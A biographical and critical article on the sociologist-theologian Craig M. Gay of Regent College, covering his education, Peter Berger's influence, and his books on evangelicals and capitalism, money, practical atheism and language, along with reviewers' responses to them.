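# Craig M. Gay: Sociologist of Modernity and Professor at Regent College

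## Education and career

Craig M. Gay is a sociologist and theologian who teaches interdisciplinary studies at Regent College, a graduate school of Christian studies in Vancouver, Canada. He has written five books, one each on capitalism, modern secular life, money, language and technology. Readers interested in AI are most likely to know him for the last, *Modern Technology and the Human Future* (2018), a Christian critique of where technology is heading. In Regent College's interview *Craig Gay on Technology*, he argued that calculations of cost and profit push technology toward automation, because people are expensive and hard to predict while machines are fast and fairly cheap. In the book he also raises concerns about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits, including those of the body. Gay came to these subjects late. His first book, about how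 evangelical Christians argue over capitalism, appeared in 1991.

### From Silicon Valley to Boston

Gay grew up in Silicon Valley in the 1960s and 1970s and saw the early years of the computer industry there. Talking to Regent College shortly before he launched the technology book, he called this "a kind of happy accident" that had given him some insider's knowledge of how the industry develops. (The launch took place in January 2019, according to Church for Vancouver's *Book Launch Lecture*; the interview carries a date one year too early.)

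Alden Bass writes in *A Review of Modern Technology and the Human Future* that Gay spent his early years working for his father's technology start-up. Bass does not name the company or describe the work, and in the same sentence he places Gay at "Regent University", which is a different school, in Virginia. The start-up claim is broadly consistent with Gay's own account of his upbringing, but it relies on Bass's account.

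Gay's degrees are better documented. Regent College's *Academic Catalogue 2011-2012* lists a BS from Stanford, a Diploma in Christian Studies and an MTS (a master's degree in theological studies) from Regent, and a PhD from Boston University, but gives no years or subjects. The diploma, at least in 2011, took as little as one year, and the college recommended it to people on leave from a job who wanted to think about their vocation. Gay studied at the school where he later taught, which is common at Regent. Nine of the nineteen people on that year's main faculty list held a Regent qualification.

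The catalogue also omits the field of his doctorate. It was probably sociology, since Mars Hill Audio, which produces recorded interviews on Christianity and culture, introduces him as a sociologist, and he has published in the *American Journal of Sociology*. His first book, *With Liberty and Justice for Whom?* (1991), is a revision of his Boston University thesis, according to a library record that doesn't give the thesis's title or date. He must have finished the thesis by 1991.

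### Peter Berger and secularization

Peter Berger, then one of the best-known sociologists of religion in the world, wrote the foreword to that first book, according to the First Things review *Evangelicals and Capitalism*. Berger had taught at Boston University since 1981 and had directed a research institute there since 1985, according to Boston University's *Peter L. Berger* (2009), so the two men were very probably at the university at the same time. Gay's topic was also close to that of Berger's *The Capitalist Revolution*, published in 1986.

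It is unclear whether Berger supervised the thesis. Neither the library record nor the *First Things* review mentions a supervisor. The obituary in *Why Christian Scholars Loved Peter Berger* (Christianity Today, 2017) names one former graduate student, the sociologist James Davison Hunter, and does not mention Gay.

Gay and Berger worked together again nearly twenty years later. Berger edited *Between Relativism and Fundamentalism* (2009), in which writers from several Christian traditions and one Jewish tradition look for a position between the view that no religious claim can be true for everybody and the view that one's own group has the whole truth. Mallard (2010) notes in *Cultural tightrope walking* that the essays grew out of a consultation at Berger's institute. Gay's chapter is "Evangelicals in search of a political theology". Judging by the book's contents, it belongs with the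 three essays that Berger grouped as sociological descriptions, ahead of the theological ones, so Berger seems to have wanted Gay to contribute as a sociologist.

Berger (1929–2017) was born in Vienna and was a lay Lutheran. He became known for *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), which he wrote with Thomas Luckmann. They describe how people create a social world through their everyday dealings and then experience it as plain fact. On this view, culture is strongest where nobody notices it. Berger applied the idea to religion in *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), the book that matters most for understanding Gay's later writing on modern life.

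Secularization is the process by which religion loses its hold on institutions, culture and how people think. Berger's explanation of it starts from religion's role as a kind of canopy over society. Religion gives people reasons for suffering and crisis, and it lends authority to their institutions by connecting them with a power beyond the human. But it can do this only while the people around a believer take it for granted too. Berger called the social surroundings that make a belief feel obvious a "plausibility structure".

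According to the entry *Berger, Peter L* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Berger thought that secularization and pluralism reinforce each other. Secularization weakens the surroundings on which a single dominant religion depended, making room for rival beliefs, a condition Berger called pluralism. People who live among competing accounts of the world find it harder to take any of them for granted, which weakens religion further. Faith moves out of public institutions and into private life, where people choose it and may later revise it. Berger called this "the heretical imperative", playing on the Greek word for choice from which "heresy" comes.

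Berger later retracted part of this argument. Travel outside the West in the late 1960s and early 1970s made him doubt that secularization was inevitable. The strength of religion in the United States and the Global South eventually led him to disavow the claim that modern societies must become less religious, but he kept his argument about pluralism. His doubts were well over a decade old when Gay's *With Liberty and Justice for Whom?* came out. A student who read Berger in Boston in those years would have found more an account of how modern surroundings change what believers take for granted than a forecast of religion's death.

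In the foreword, Berger used the phrase "cognitive contamination". According to First Things, he defined it as the "gradual, typically unconscious process of adaptation to the prevailing worldview." On this account, a believer can keep professing the same creed while picking up the assumptions of the people he argues with. Berger was worried about evangelicals who had done this in arguments over capitalism.

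Gay differs from Berger on method. Berger held that sociologists of religion should practise "methodological atheism", setting their own theology aside while they work, because social science cannot settle whether a religious claim is true. Berger also wrote theology, including *A Rumor of Angels* (1969), but he wanted to keep it separate from his sociology. Gay combines the two. His recorded course *Christian Faith and Practice in the (Post) Modern World* has lectures on the rationalization and privatization of modern consciousness, both standard themes in the sociology of religion, followed by one titled "An Evangelical Response to Secularization". A sociologist who shares Berger's view could object that Gay's analysis of modern society is no longer independent of his religious response to it. Gay's likely readers, who share his faith and want to know how to respond to secularization, would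 probably not see this as a fault.

### Regent College and interdisciplinary studies

The school where he teaches helps explain the mixture. Regent's founders wanted to give graduate-level theological education to lay Christians who did not plan to become clergy, and the school added training for pastors later. The 2011–12 catalogue describes a deliberately small school without departments, on the campus of the University of British Columbia. Regent is affiliated with the university but sets its own curriculum. The Association of Theological Schools, which accredits seminaries in the United States and Canada, has accredited it since 1985.

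Regent is also an evangelical school, part of the branch of Protestantism that stresses the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and the duty to bear witness to Christ. According to the same catalogue, every teacher must sign the college's statement of belief each year, "without reservation". The statement includes the trustworthiness of Scripture, the sacrifice of Christ and his expected return. Gay's Christian premises are therefore a condition of his post as well as a personal conviction, and he writes mostly for readers who share them.

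At Regent, "interdisciplinary" always means theology combined with another field, whereas in a general university the word can cover any two fields. Regent College's *Introducing the Loren and Mary Ruth Wilkinson Chair of Interdisciplinary Studies*, an announcement from 2026, traces this to the school's founding and to the conviction that theology must stay in constant conversation with other fields, including those usually regarded as purely secular. The courses connect Christianity with subjects such as philosophy, economics, psychology and medicine, and master's students can concentrate in interdisciplinary studies. In his review *Modern Technology and the Human Future*, David Gill (2021) explains Gay's title more plainly, saying that he approaches a topic from several sides, such as theology, history, business, sociology and engineering.

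Regent College's page *Craig M. Gay* lists his areas of expertise as secularization and modern social theory, modern philosophy, Christianity and economics, and "philosophy of theology". This range is narrower than Gill's list and does not include engineering or computer science.

### Posts and courses

It is not clear when Gay joined the faculty, because his page on the Regent site gives no starting year. The 2011–12 catalogue lists him as a full professor with two administrative jobs, so he must have arrived earlier.

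Those two jobs were associate academic dean and interim director of the college's John Richard Allison Library. ReligionLink's *Craig M. Gay*, an undated entry in a directory of experts for journalists, also lists him as associate academic dean. He has edited *Crux*, a quarterly journal of Christian thought and opinion by Regent's faculty and alumni. The evidence for this is two undated biographies, one with his recorded course and one in ReFrame's *Speakers*, which belongs to a Regent video course. Both list his 2008 book but not his 2018 one, which dates them to the years between. The ReFrame biography also lists him as director of Regent's Master of Theology (ThM) programme, as does Give and Take's *Craig M. Gay*, the guest biography for a November 2019 podcast episode.

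By July 2026 his page at Regent listed him instead as secretary of the college's Anglican Studies Program. He is an ordained deacon in the Anglican Church in North America, which conservative Anglicans founded in 2009 after breaking with the established Anglican churches of the United States and Canada.

His current courses include "Christian Faith & Practice in a (Post) Modern World" and "Technology, Wilderness & Creation". He teaches the second with his wife, Julie Lane Gay. Loren Wilkinson, who taught at Regent from 1981 until he retired in 2016, developed it with his wife, Mary Ruth, under the title "Wilderness, Technology & Creation". The Wilkinsons taught the course, known at Regent as the "boat course", for many years before they handed it on to other faculty. Regent therefore taught about technology, alongside wilderness and the doctrine of creation, before Gay published a book about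 it.

Gay has also taught economics from a Christian standpoint. He and Paul Oslington, a professor at Australian Catholic University, gave the lecture series *Christianity the Economic Order*, which covers the history of economic analysis, globalization and the theology of economic life. The lecture "Pyramids of Sacrifice" takes its title from Berger's 1975 book on development and political ethics, and "Propositions on Prosperity, Equality, and Liberty" echoes the subtitle of his *The Capitalist Revolution*.

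Gay was probably still on Regent's regular faculty in late 2026, though the college has not stated whether he works full-time. The July 2026 page lists courses for him to teach but gives no rank. Regent College's *Emeriti*, the list of retired professors as of August 2026, has two titles in interdisciplinary studies, and both match older colleagues, Maxine Hancock and Wilkinson. Regent College's *Part Time and Visiting* does not include Gay among the part-time teachers for 2023–24. The college planned to begin a search in the fall of 2026 to fill a new chair in interdisciplinary studies, named after the Wilkinsons. The announcement does not connect that search with Gay's own post.

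Gay's books are *With Liberty and Justice for Whom?* (1991), *The Way of the (Modern) World* (1998), *Cash Values* (2003 in Australia, 2004 in the United States), *Dialogue, Catalogue and Monologue* (2008) and *Modern Technology and the Human Future* (2018). He and C. Peter Molloy edited the collection *The Way of Truth in the Present Age* (1999).

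## His books on capitalism and money

Gay's first book, *With Liberty and Justice for Whom?* (1991), is about American evangelicals in the 1970s and 1980s who agreed on the authority of the Bible but disagreed about whether a Christian could approve of capitalism. He spends roughly two-thirds of the book describing the writers' views and the rest trying to explain why they disagreed. He mostly leaves out his own economic opinions. He shares more of them in *Cash Values* (2003), a short book about what happens to people who measure nearly everything in money.

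### Left, right and centre

Gay sorts evangelical intellectuals by their verdict on capitalism. Those on the left regard it as oppression. According to *First Things*, they see it as a system that covers politics and social life as well as economics, and they expect a more moral society only after capitalism is gone. Reviewers of the book do not say whom Gay puts in this group. The likeliest example is Jim Wallis of Sojourners, an activist Christian community in Washington that published a magazine of the same name. Crouse (2013), in *The Cross and Reaganomics*, notes that people often called Sojourners the "evangelical left", though some conservatives doubted that its members were evangelicals.

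Writers on the right defend capitalism against these critics. They see it as an efficient way to organize production and exchange when goods are scarce, and as only one of several institutions, alongside the church, the family and the state. First Things names Ronald Nash, Herbert Schlossberg and P. J. Hill as moderates in this camp. Gay also includes the theonomists, or Christian Reconstructionists, who want biblical law to govern modern society and treat capitalism as the economic system God ordained.

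The centre consists of people who find capitalism a "cause for concern" without condemning it. Gay divides it into an "evangelical mainstream", represented by the theologian Carl F. H. Henry, and a more progressive wing that includes the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff. The progressives accept that markets create wealth and that the state should leave room for families and churches. But Gay points out that their proposals, which include a much more active state, could restrict the independence they want to protect.

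The left and right disagree partly because they mean different things by "capitalism". Proof that markets raise incomes will not persuade someone who uses the word for a whole social order, including its inequalities and culture. In Christianity Today's *This World's Too Much Our Home*, Michael Cromartie tells of a left-leaning philosopher who, after two days of debating economists and biblical scholars, conceded that free markets were better at producing wealth and helping the poor, but protested that he still didn't like Disney World. The story fits Gay's view that the factions are really fighting over "entirely different socio-cultural visions of American society".

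Gay is less clear about how deep the disagreement goes. In a passage quoted by Richard Godden in *"With Liberty & Justice for Whom?" by Craig M Gay*, he says that evangelicals share norms and values but disagree about whether capitalism promotes or prevents them. In passages that Cromartie quotes, he says that the wider moral debate suffers from "logically incompatible" definitions of justice, and that even people who base justice on revelation disagree about what it is. Some mean equality of opportunity, for example, and others equality of result. Better evidence about poverty might change the minds of people who share a goal, but it would be much less likely to persuade people who disagree about what justice requires.

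The three categories have not held up well. Godden, a lawyer who reviewed the book about twenty-five years after it came out, doubts that the two wings of the centre have much in common. He thinks the mainstream leans moderately right and the progressives fit better with the left. The First Things reviewer had made nearly the same complaint in 1992, and both objected to grouping the theonomists with moderate defenders of the market. Gay admitted the scheme was arbitrary. The centre looks like its weakest part, especially since, as he observes, the group has no economic programme of its own.

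### New Class theory and cognitive contamination

Gay uses social class to explain why people with the same Bible divide in this way. In New Class theory, which Godden says Gay takes from Berger, the American middle class has two parts. The older business class makes and distributes goods and services. The New Class, which includes academics and journalists, works with knowledge and symbols and tends to be liberal and secular. Gay argues that the evangelical left has sided with the New Class and the evangelical right with the business class.

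Each side has struck what Gay calls a "cognitive bargain" with its secular counterpart. It adopts that class's assumptions and policies and plays down the otherworldly parts of its own faith. This would explain why the evangelical argument over economics looks so much like the secular one with Bible passages added. Gay objects on theological grounds that both sides treat economic life as ultimate, when for a Christian it should matter a good deal but come second to God.

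Cognitive contamination, the slow and mostly unnoticed adaptation that Berger warned of in the foreword, explains how believers could do this without deciding to. Gay thinks left-wing evangelicals show how the process works. They began with ethical objections to capitalism, drawn from Scripture. Over time they fitted these into a theory of history in which God is always at work liberating the poor. Conversion then came to mean joining a political cause. By the end, Gay says, they had widened their idea of theological authority to include "neo-Marxist socioeconomic analysis", and their hope for God's kingdom had shrunk to what might happen within history.

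The class theory is weaker than this description of changing beliefs. Gay called his own use of it "provocative, to say the least", and First Things notes that some people in New Class occupations do not share that class's politics. The theory also has trouble with the intellectuals Gay writes about. Nash was a philosopher and Hill an economist, so by occupation they belong to the New Class as much as Wolterstorff does. The theory can still hold if a writer's class is the one he identifies with, which is how First Things reads Gay. But it then needs something other than occupation to explain why one professor identifies with business and another does not.

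Such an explanation also can't show whether an evangelical's economic views are right. If he got them from his colleagues, he may have been careless about his reasons, but the views could still be correct. It would help to know, as Godden asks, whether critics are comparing capitalism with an ideal or with the alternatives actually available. Gay suggests how to improve the debate in a 33-page epilogue, which Godden found disappointing and not very clear. Cromartie drew simpler advice from the book, that Christ stands in judgment over every economic programme, so Christians should argue for theirs with humility.

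### Is the left worse?

The reviewer in First Things, an evangelical who studied economic development, thought Gay had been too polite. The reviewer argued that Gay makes the faults of left and right look equal by criticizing them in matching terms, when the left's compromises are more dangerous. The layout also makes the centre look better than it is, since readers tend to assume that whoever stands in the middle is the most balanced. The reviewer would have grouped the moderate right with the evangelical mainstream, as those who had best resisted secularization, and moved the progressives to the left.

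Gay's evidence supports part of this. His evidence about the left concerns doctrine itself, specifically what counts as an authority and what Christians hope for. The reviewer quotes nothing comparable about the moderate right. Godden, too, thought left-wing readers would suspect Gay of laying the foundations for a right-of-centre view without fully justifying it.

But Gay himself says that both sides have "succumbed to an ideological abuse of Scripture", and Cromartie, who worked at a Washington think tank on ethics and public policy, found the book evenhanded. The First Things reviewer relies on Berger's foreword for the claim that the left's compromises are worse. Berger was hardly neutral on the subject. Amy Sherman (1990), in First Things' *Christians and Economic Development*, quotes him as saying in 1984 that he had become "much more emphatically pro-capitalist". The reviewer's own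 sympathies also show in the criticism that the centre's policies fail to help the poor. That is an economic judgment and has no bearing on who has absorbed secular assumptions.

The idea of contamination doesn't favour the right as much as the reviewer supposes, either. A right-wing evangelical with an unchanged creed may still have adopted the business class's habits of mind, which would be harder to detect. Gay's evidence does suggest that the left had changed its theology more, but the further claim that its compromises were more dangerous comes in good part from the reviewer's support for free markets.

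### *Cash Values* and the money metric

*Cash Values* began as the 2002 New College lectures, according to a blog post by Gros (2005), and is only about 110 pages long. Gay had complained in 1991 that evangelicals treat economic life as ultimate. In *Cash Values*, he describes how a market economy encourages everyone to do so.

Gay opens *Cash Values* with what Dennis McCann, in his *Review of "Cash Values"* (2005), calls a very positive assessment of why capitalism is so productive. McCann says that Gay credits capitalism with giving an unprecedented number of people a way out of poverty. Gay follows the German sociologist Max Weber in tracing part of capitalism's success to religion. Weber argued that Calvinists, who saw disciplined work as a calling from God, helped form the habits on which modern capitalism grew.

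Weber also saw that accounting mattered to culture as well as to business. A firm that keeps accounts can express wages, materials and machinery in a single unit, compare them, and see whether it has made a profit. Gay calls this common measure the "money metric", and he thinks capitalism could not work without it. He then turns from accounting to money in general, drawing on later theorists, above all Georg Simmel. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), Simmel described how money, which is only a means of getting other things, tends to become an end in itself and leads people to compare unlike things by their price.

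Gay worries that people begin to measure almost everything they do with one another in money, even outside the market. A woman deciding whether to spend Saturday helping a friend move house might, for example, work out what she could earn in those hours. She would then be weighing a friendship against a wage, though nobody is buying or selling anything. This example is not Gay's, but McCann reports that Gay warns against turning personal relationships into commodities.

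This leads to a dilemma, because capitalism depends on moral habits that it did not create and that the money metric wears away. The First Things reviewer had listed some of these habits in 1992, including discipline, integrity, fairness and a willingness to wait for rewards. Someone who keeps a promise only after checking that it is profitable is less safe to trade with. McCann compares Gay's dilemma to the one in Daniel Bell's *The Cultural Contradictions of Capitalism* (1976), which is more about consumption. In Bell's version, capitalism needs people to be thrifty and hard-working as producers but encourages them to indulge themselves as shoppers. McCann does not say that Gay took the idea from Bell.

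The reviewer who had wanted Gay to be harder on the left cited Pope John Paul II, blamed the excesses of capitalism on a weakened culture, and largely excused the economic system itself. If Gay is right about the money metric, however, the system helps weaken the culture. McCann thinks this is the book's most useful point for evangelicals, who often worry about the decline of personal morality and family life but pay little attention to how money affects both.

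Gay seems to rely mainly on social theory to establish how far the money metric has spread, which is a factual question. Gros thought Gay had overstated the case. He wrote that money was no longer so absolute a measure of value in developed economies, though it had nearly become one in India, where he was living. He also found the book dated, with too much about production and too little about consumption. Gros offers no data either, and his objection is mostly about degree. The dilemma would still exist if money had become the measure of value in only some of the areas Gay describes.

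### Shrewd stewardship

Gay advises Christians to practise "shrewd stewardship". A steward looks after someone else's property, in this case God's. The phrase probably alludes to the parable in Luke 16 about a manager whose master praises his shrewdness. That passage ends with the warning that nobody can serve both God and mammon. Gay thinks it is unrealistic for Christians to opt out of the market or devote their lives to building an alternative. He says they should stay in it, use money competently, and remember how easily it becomes an idol. He also suggests that they treat the market's financial anxieties with a certain "lightheartedness", an idea he borrows from Richard John Neuhaus, the editor of *First Things* and a defender of the market economy.

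Gay thinks the belief that life is a gift makes this possible. People who receive the world as a gift from God have a reason to value things other than their price. In a passage Gros quotes, Gay says that the solution lies less in reasserting different values than in "the recovery of a way of seeing the world". Gros agreed with him about this, despite his complaints.

McCann did not think this was enough. "Attitude adjustment is always good for the soul", he wrote, but Gay had described a problem built into the economic system and then prescribed a change of attitude. McCann wanted him to say what families and churches might do differently, such as making presents for Christmas and Easter and giving one another time where they would normally spend money. A congregation might try to run its whole common life as an exchange of gifts, which might lead its members to reconsider what the Bible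 says about economic justice. McCann conceded that Gay could be right that shrewd stewardship is Christians' only option, but he wanted them to examine more radical possibilities before giving up on them.

The disagreement is over whether a believer can keep seeing the world as a gift while working and shopping among people who price everything, or needs a community that does some of its dealings without money. Gay's intellectual background supports McCann's position here. If Berger was right about how much belief depends on the company people keep, a Christian who changes only his attitude while still living by the money metric all week will struggle to maintain the new attitude.

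Gay could reply that capitalism relieves poverty partly because it measures things in money, so a large economy of gifts would probably lose some of the productivity he praises in his first chapter. That is a good reason not to replace the market, but a much weaker reason for churches not to try McCann's proposal, since a congregation can exchange gifts while its members keep their jobs and bank accounts.

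## His books on modern secular life and language

*The Way of the (Modern) World* (1998) is about people who believe in God but mostly forget about him. Gay argues that modern institutions and habits of thought carry the theological assumption that God, supposing there is one, is "largely irrelevant to the real business of life", as he puts it in a passage that the bookseller Verbum reproduces. He calls living by this assumption practical atheism. It doesn't require disbelief, since a man can say the creed every Sunday and still plan his work and savings as an atheist would.

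Gay uses "worldliness" to mean interpreting reality in a way that leaves God out, so someone whose conduct is faultless can still be thoroughly worldly. Ken Myers, introducing an interview with him for Mars Hill Audio (1999), explains that Gay objects to using the word mainly for personal moral lapses.

Gay argues that even religious activity can be practical atheism. Ligonier's review of *The Way of the (Modern) World* quotes him as saying that practical atheism only requires the object of religion to follow "more or less 'natural' regularities". The reviewer takes him to mean a religion that people can command, and gives the example of a church whose administrators run it like a business.

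### Politics, the economy and the self

Gay thinks the sheer size of modern states encourages practical atheism. With so much technology and so many staff, a government can seem able to solve any problem. Baptist Messenger's *That pesky private/public split* quotes him saying that people may lose faith in a politician or a party, but their belief in the political process "tends to be unshakable". They look to the next government for help they might once have asked God for. Gay wants Christians to place their hope beyond anything politics can achieve, and he regards that hope as a political virtue.

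The economy, by contrast, rewards practical thinking and gives people unprecedented wealth and the time to enjoy it, so their attention stays on this life. Gay knows that Jesus warned about wealth, but he thinks modern economic life makes the old problem worse. The chapter also contains an early form of his argument about the money metric. As in *Cash Values*, he doesn't propose replacing the market. He tells Christians to recover the idea of work as a calling and to act "ethically and substantively within the system", even if they sometimes look impractical.

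Another chapter deals with the self. Gay argues that modern people define themselves by their rights and needs, and look for fulfilment in shopping and therapy, which never satisfy them for long. Baptist Messenger reports that he traces practical atheism partly to a radical faith in individual autonomy. If he is right, institutions are only part of the problem, because people bring this faith in autonomy to them.

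### Science and technology

Gay wrote his chapter on science and technology in 1998, twenty years before his book on the subject. That year he also published a 21-page article, *The Technological Ethos and the Spirit of (Post)Modern Nihilism*, in *Christian Scholar's Review*.

Gay's argument starts from the desire for control. Ligonier's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes him describing a modern society as one that sees the human task as "mastery by way of systematic manipulation". People find out how something regularly behaves and then intervene to get the result they want. This works extremely well, and its success makes God seem irrelevant. Gay says that the "practical efficacy of expertise and technique" routinely eclipses faith and prayer. For example, a farmer who used to pray for rain has less occasion to do so once he installs irrigation, even though nobody has shown him that prayer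 is useless. His children may never learn why anyone prayed about the weather.

Technology also affects which questions seem worth asking. Someone who spends the day making things work better gets used to asking what a thing is for and how to improve it. Questions about why the world exists don't lead to a result, so they come to seem idle. Nature then looks like material with no purpose except whatever people choose to give it. Gay concludes that science and technology have "largely emptied the world of religious meaning".

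This chapter is central to the book because the same desire for control appears in the others. According to Myers, Gay finds the assumption that people can control reality "by rational-technical means" in democracy and capitalism too. A government department that manages the population through statistics is using a kind of technology, even if it owns no machines.

Gay wants Christians to have an account of nature that is compatible with scientific inquiry but doesn't lead people to think science can explain what nature and their own lives mean. He finds this account in the doctrine that creation is contingent. The world is distinct from God, so it has an order of its own that scientists can study. But it also depends on God for its existence, so a complete description of that order would still not explain why the world exists or what it is for.

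An engineer could accept this doctrine without changing a single calculation, which makes it easy to reconcile with science. But if the engineer has learned from daily work to ignore God, as Gay argues, a belief that makes no difference to that work may not be enough to change the habit.

A short First Things post, *Modernity thesis revisited*, accepts that technological modernity tempts people in the way Gay describes but sees "nothing fundamentally new" in it. It treats worldliness as an old temptation and says Christians should resist this form of it like any other. The writer then partly backs away from this view by quoting the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who described technology as a power that masters the people who think they are using it. *Out of Control* has a better answer to the objection. It argues that people have always wanted to run the world in God's place, but that only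 the modern West has built that wish so thoroughly into its institutions. A temptation that comes with every visit to a hospital or a bank is harder to notice than an occasional one. This supports Gay's claim that practical atheism is especially tempting now, though it doesn't show that most believers give in to it.

### Protestantism and the theology of personhood

Gay holds Protestants partly responsible. He traces the links between Protestantism and capitalism that Weber made famous and argues that they ended in radical individualism and materialism. Michael Federici, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the Russell Kirk Center, found this argument perhaps its most interesting part, though he noted that it was not original. In the Mars Hill interview, Gay added that much modern Christian doctrine shares the desire to control the world. Because this control seemed to succeed,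 Western churches were tempted to think there was no other world by which to judge this one. He defended the otherworldliness that embarrasses many Christians because it had led Christians to value people for something other than property and power.

His remedy is a theology of personhood drawn from the doctrine of the Trinity, the Christian belief that God is three persons, Father, Son and Holy Spirit, in relation to one another. Gay concludes from this that persons are basic to reality, and that human beings become themselves in relation to God and other people. He borrows the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between meeting someone as a "Thou", a person who can address us, and handling them as an "It". Gay thinks a completely secular society would be "impersonal and inhumane" as well as godless, because the habit of control leads people to treat more and more of the world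 as an "It". In an interview with Mars Hill Audio (2020), he was still recommending this theology as an answer to technology.

Patience is the chief virtue in this theology, because people can't make God appear by using the right method and so have to wait. For the same reason, Gay says that people need a new heart, which only God can give, rather than "better tools", "more information" or even better theories. Gay therefore puts the conversion of souls first.

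Gay offers Christians four pieces of advice, which Ligonier summarizes. They shouldn't assume they need a new way to present the gospel when people ignore it. They shouldn't withdraw from modern society. They should aim their protests at the therapeutic outlook and the wish to define oneself. Their criticism should be truly theological, perhaps with help from early Christian interpreters of the Bible. Gay doesn't expect the Church to transform modern culture as it once transformed the Roman world, because modern people have already absorbed a diluted Christianity that leaves them resistant to undiluted Christianity.

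### Federici's objections

Federici thinks that Gay neglects liberalism, the political tradition that puts individual liberty first. In his view, liberalism did as much as anything to remove spiritual concerns from public life, and science and technology then took their place. If that is right, Gay's chapter on technology describes only a later stage of the process.

Gay partly addresses this when he criticizes faith in individual autonomy, an idea close to the center of liberalism. Regent Audio's recorded course *Christian Faith and Practice in a (Post) Modern World* (2014) also includes a lecture on liberal democracy. But a criticism of autonomy doesn't explain how liberal states made religion a private matter, and Federici seems right that Gay's book needed such an explanation. Liberalism can't be the full explanation either, since the illiberal Soviet government also drove religion out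 of public life, closing monasteries and killing or imprisoning clergy (Berger 2015).

Federici also complains that Gay says little about ethical conduct. Gay tells Christians to act "ethically" in the market but does not say what that involves. He discusses Aristotle's science but not his ethics. Federici would have put self-restraint ahead of patience, as the more obvious virtue for a culture that wants to control everything.

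This objection holds up even though Gay was writing for Christians, because a Christian accountant needs practical guidance at work as much as anyone. McCann made much the same complaint about *Cash Values* a few years later. Halliday (1999), in *The Way of the (Modern) World*, praised the book's solutions as "realistic but challenging". But the Ligonier reviewer, who also admired the book, said it did not offer prescriptive solutions and added some of his own, such as keeping congregations small and local. Gay could reply that a list of rules might become one more technique for managing life without God. That is a reason to be wary of rules, but he could still have given examples.

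Federici's third objection is that only believers could accept the remedy. He asks why a world that has rejected Christianity should be expected to accept trinitarian theology. This criticism of Gay's plan fails because Gay calls the study "evangelical", writes for Christians and warns them to expect resistance. Federici also asks what could open people to God's grace, and Gay's answer is that God can. Gay didn't promise to help unbelievers who find modern life impersonal, and this answer will give them little help.

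Federici makes a related point, that Gay uses Christian symbols as if their meaning were plain even though he argues that modern culture has made them opaque. This is harder to answer. Gay's Christian readers live in that culture too, and if he is right about them, many will agree with everything he says about the Trinity without seeing how it relates to their jobs.

Federici also thought that Gay rejected nearly everything modern. Gay sounds more moderate in his 2009 review of *After Modernity?*, a collection of essays edited by the philosopher James K. A. Smith. Several contributors wanted to fundamentally rethink liberal democracy and capitalism, and Gay remarked drily that in their view "very little would seem to be right" with modernity. He agreed with the theologian Michael Horton that the secular order has a limited but real value until God's kingdom comes, and wrote that Christians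 need "a balanced theology of the secular". Gay had already defended scientific inquiry and work within the market in 1998, so the review may show a change in emphasis more than a change in his views, but it does supply something Federici had found lacking.

### Practical atheism after Berger's change of mind

Gay relied heavily on Berger. Two years before Gay's book came out, Berger (1996) publicly rejected the theory that modernization must make people less religious, calling it "essentially mistaken" in *Secularism in retreat*. He wrote that the world was "as furiously religious as it ever was", except in Western Europe and among an international class of people with a Western-style higher education. He pointed to the revival of Islam and the spread of evangelical Protestantism. Churches that had tried hardest to adapt to modern ideas were mostly shrinking, while conservative ones grew.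 He later summed up his new position in *Secularization Falsified*, published in First Things, writing that modernity is "not necessarily secularizing; it is necessarily pluralizing".

None of this directly refutes Gay, because practical atheism is a claim about how believers live, and a country could be full of churchgoers who ignore God the rest of the week. Berger also still thought that modern societies need a powerful secular way of speaking and reasoning. As he put it in 2015, nobody can fly an aeroplane on the principles of Islamic law or use the Talmud as a handbook for heart surgery.

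Berger's view of the surgeon poses a difficulty for Gay's argument. According to The Gospel Coalition's review of *The Many Altars of Modernity*, Berger's late book on pluralism, believers who follow purely secular procedures at work are acting "as if God did not exist", which is almost exactly Gay's subtitle. But Berger thought that most of them do this without much damage to their faith, thinking one way in the operating theatre and another in church. Gay's argument requires the secular way of thinking to spread into the rest of life.

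Gay's thesis plainly doesn't fit some cases. Berger reported in 1996 that Latin Americans who became Protestants, many of them Pentecostals, took on new attitudes to work, spending and education, so their religion was changing their everyday lives. The thesis probably fits Berger's second exception better: the highly educated, who include many of Gay's likely readers and most students at a graduate school.

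The Gospel Coalition's reviewer raises a problem for both Berger and Gay. Berger had said that even a sixteenth-century Spanish nun was acting as if God did not exist when she put her convent's accounts in order. The reviewer replies that she could have done it because she expected God to hold her responsible for the money. Gay ought to agree, since he advises treating ordinary work as a calling. But an atheist might keep identical accounts, so nobody can detect practical atheism from conduct alone. It depends on what people think they are doing, and someone would have to ask them to find out how common it is. Gay instead relies mostly on social theorists, whom Federici thought he quoted too much.

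Berger's later work also casts doubt on how Gay explains modernity. The reviewer says Berger opposed thinkers who blame modern troubles on bad ideas and hope to cure them with better ones. People who live next door to followers of other religions must choose what to believe, whatever their theology. Gay is open to this criticism because he starts from an idea hidden in modern institutions, though he also denies that better ideas are enough. His 2014 course included a lecture on pluralization but presented the weakening of Christian institutions and understanding as the main problem.

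Practical atheism still works as a description of a temptation despite Berger's change of mind, but Gay does not seem to have provided the evidence needed to show that most believers actually give in to it.

### *Dialogue, Catalogue and Monologue*

Gay applied the contrast between persons and things to language in *Dialogue, Catalogue and Monologue* (2008). The subtitle, *Personal, Impersonal, and Depersonalizing Ways to Use Words*, describes the three terms in order. In dialogue, people speak to one another as persons. A catalogue uses words impersonally to describe and sort things, as a botanist does when listing the plants in a valley. Monologue is depersonalizing, presumably because the speaker leaves the other person no room to answer.

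In an interview about the book, which Mars Hill Audio (2026) released in full, Gay calls impersonal observation extraordinarily valuable and necessary, but he objects to treating it as the only way to know anything. He compares it to seeing, which a person can do from a distance, and contrasts it with hearing, which here means receiving words from another person or from God. The botanist can learn a great deal about a valley by looking, but a friend has to tell her whether he forgives her.

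Gay also denies that language is merely a tool, something people could put down and still be complete. He believes that God made human beings in his image and that God is the living Word, so he sees speaking and listening as part of what people are. In his view, people grow or decline with the words they use and hear. When people make a promise, for example, they commit themselves along with their words, so breaking it harms more than the exchange of information. Gay's reason for this view is theological, but someone who doesn't share his faith could accept much of it, because children learn to be people largely by being spoken to.

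## How he came to technology, and what he says about AI

Gay told Regent College that he has always mainly wanted to understand "where we are, what's going on, how we got here", and that people who ask this can't help wondering about modern technology too. He regards his Silicon Valley childhood as incidental to his interest in technology.

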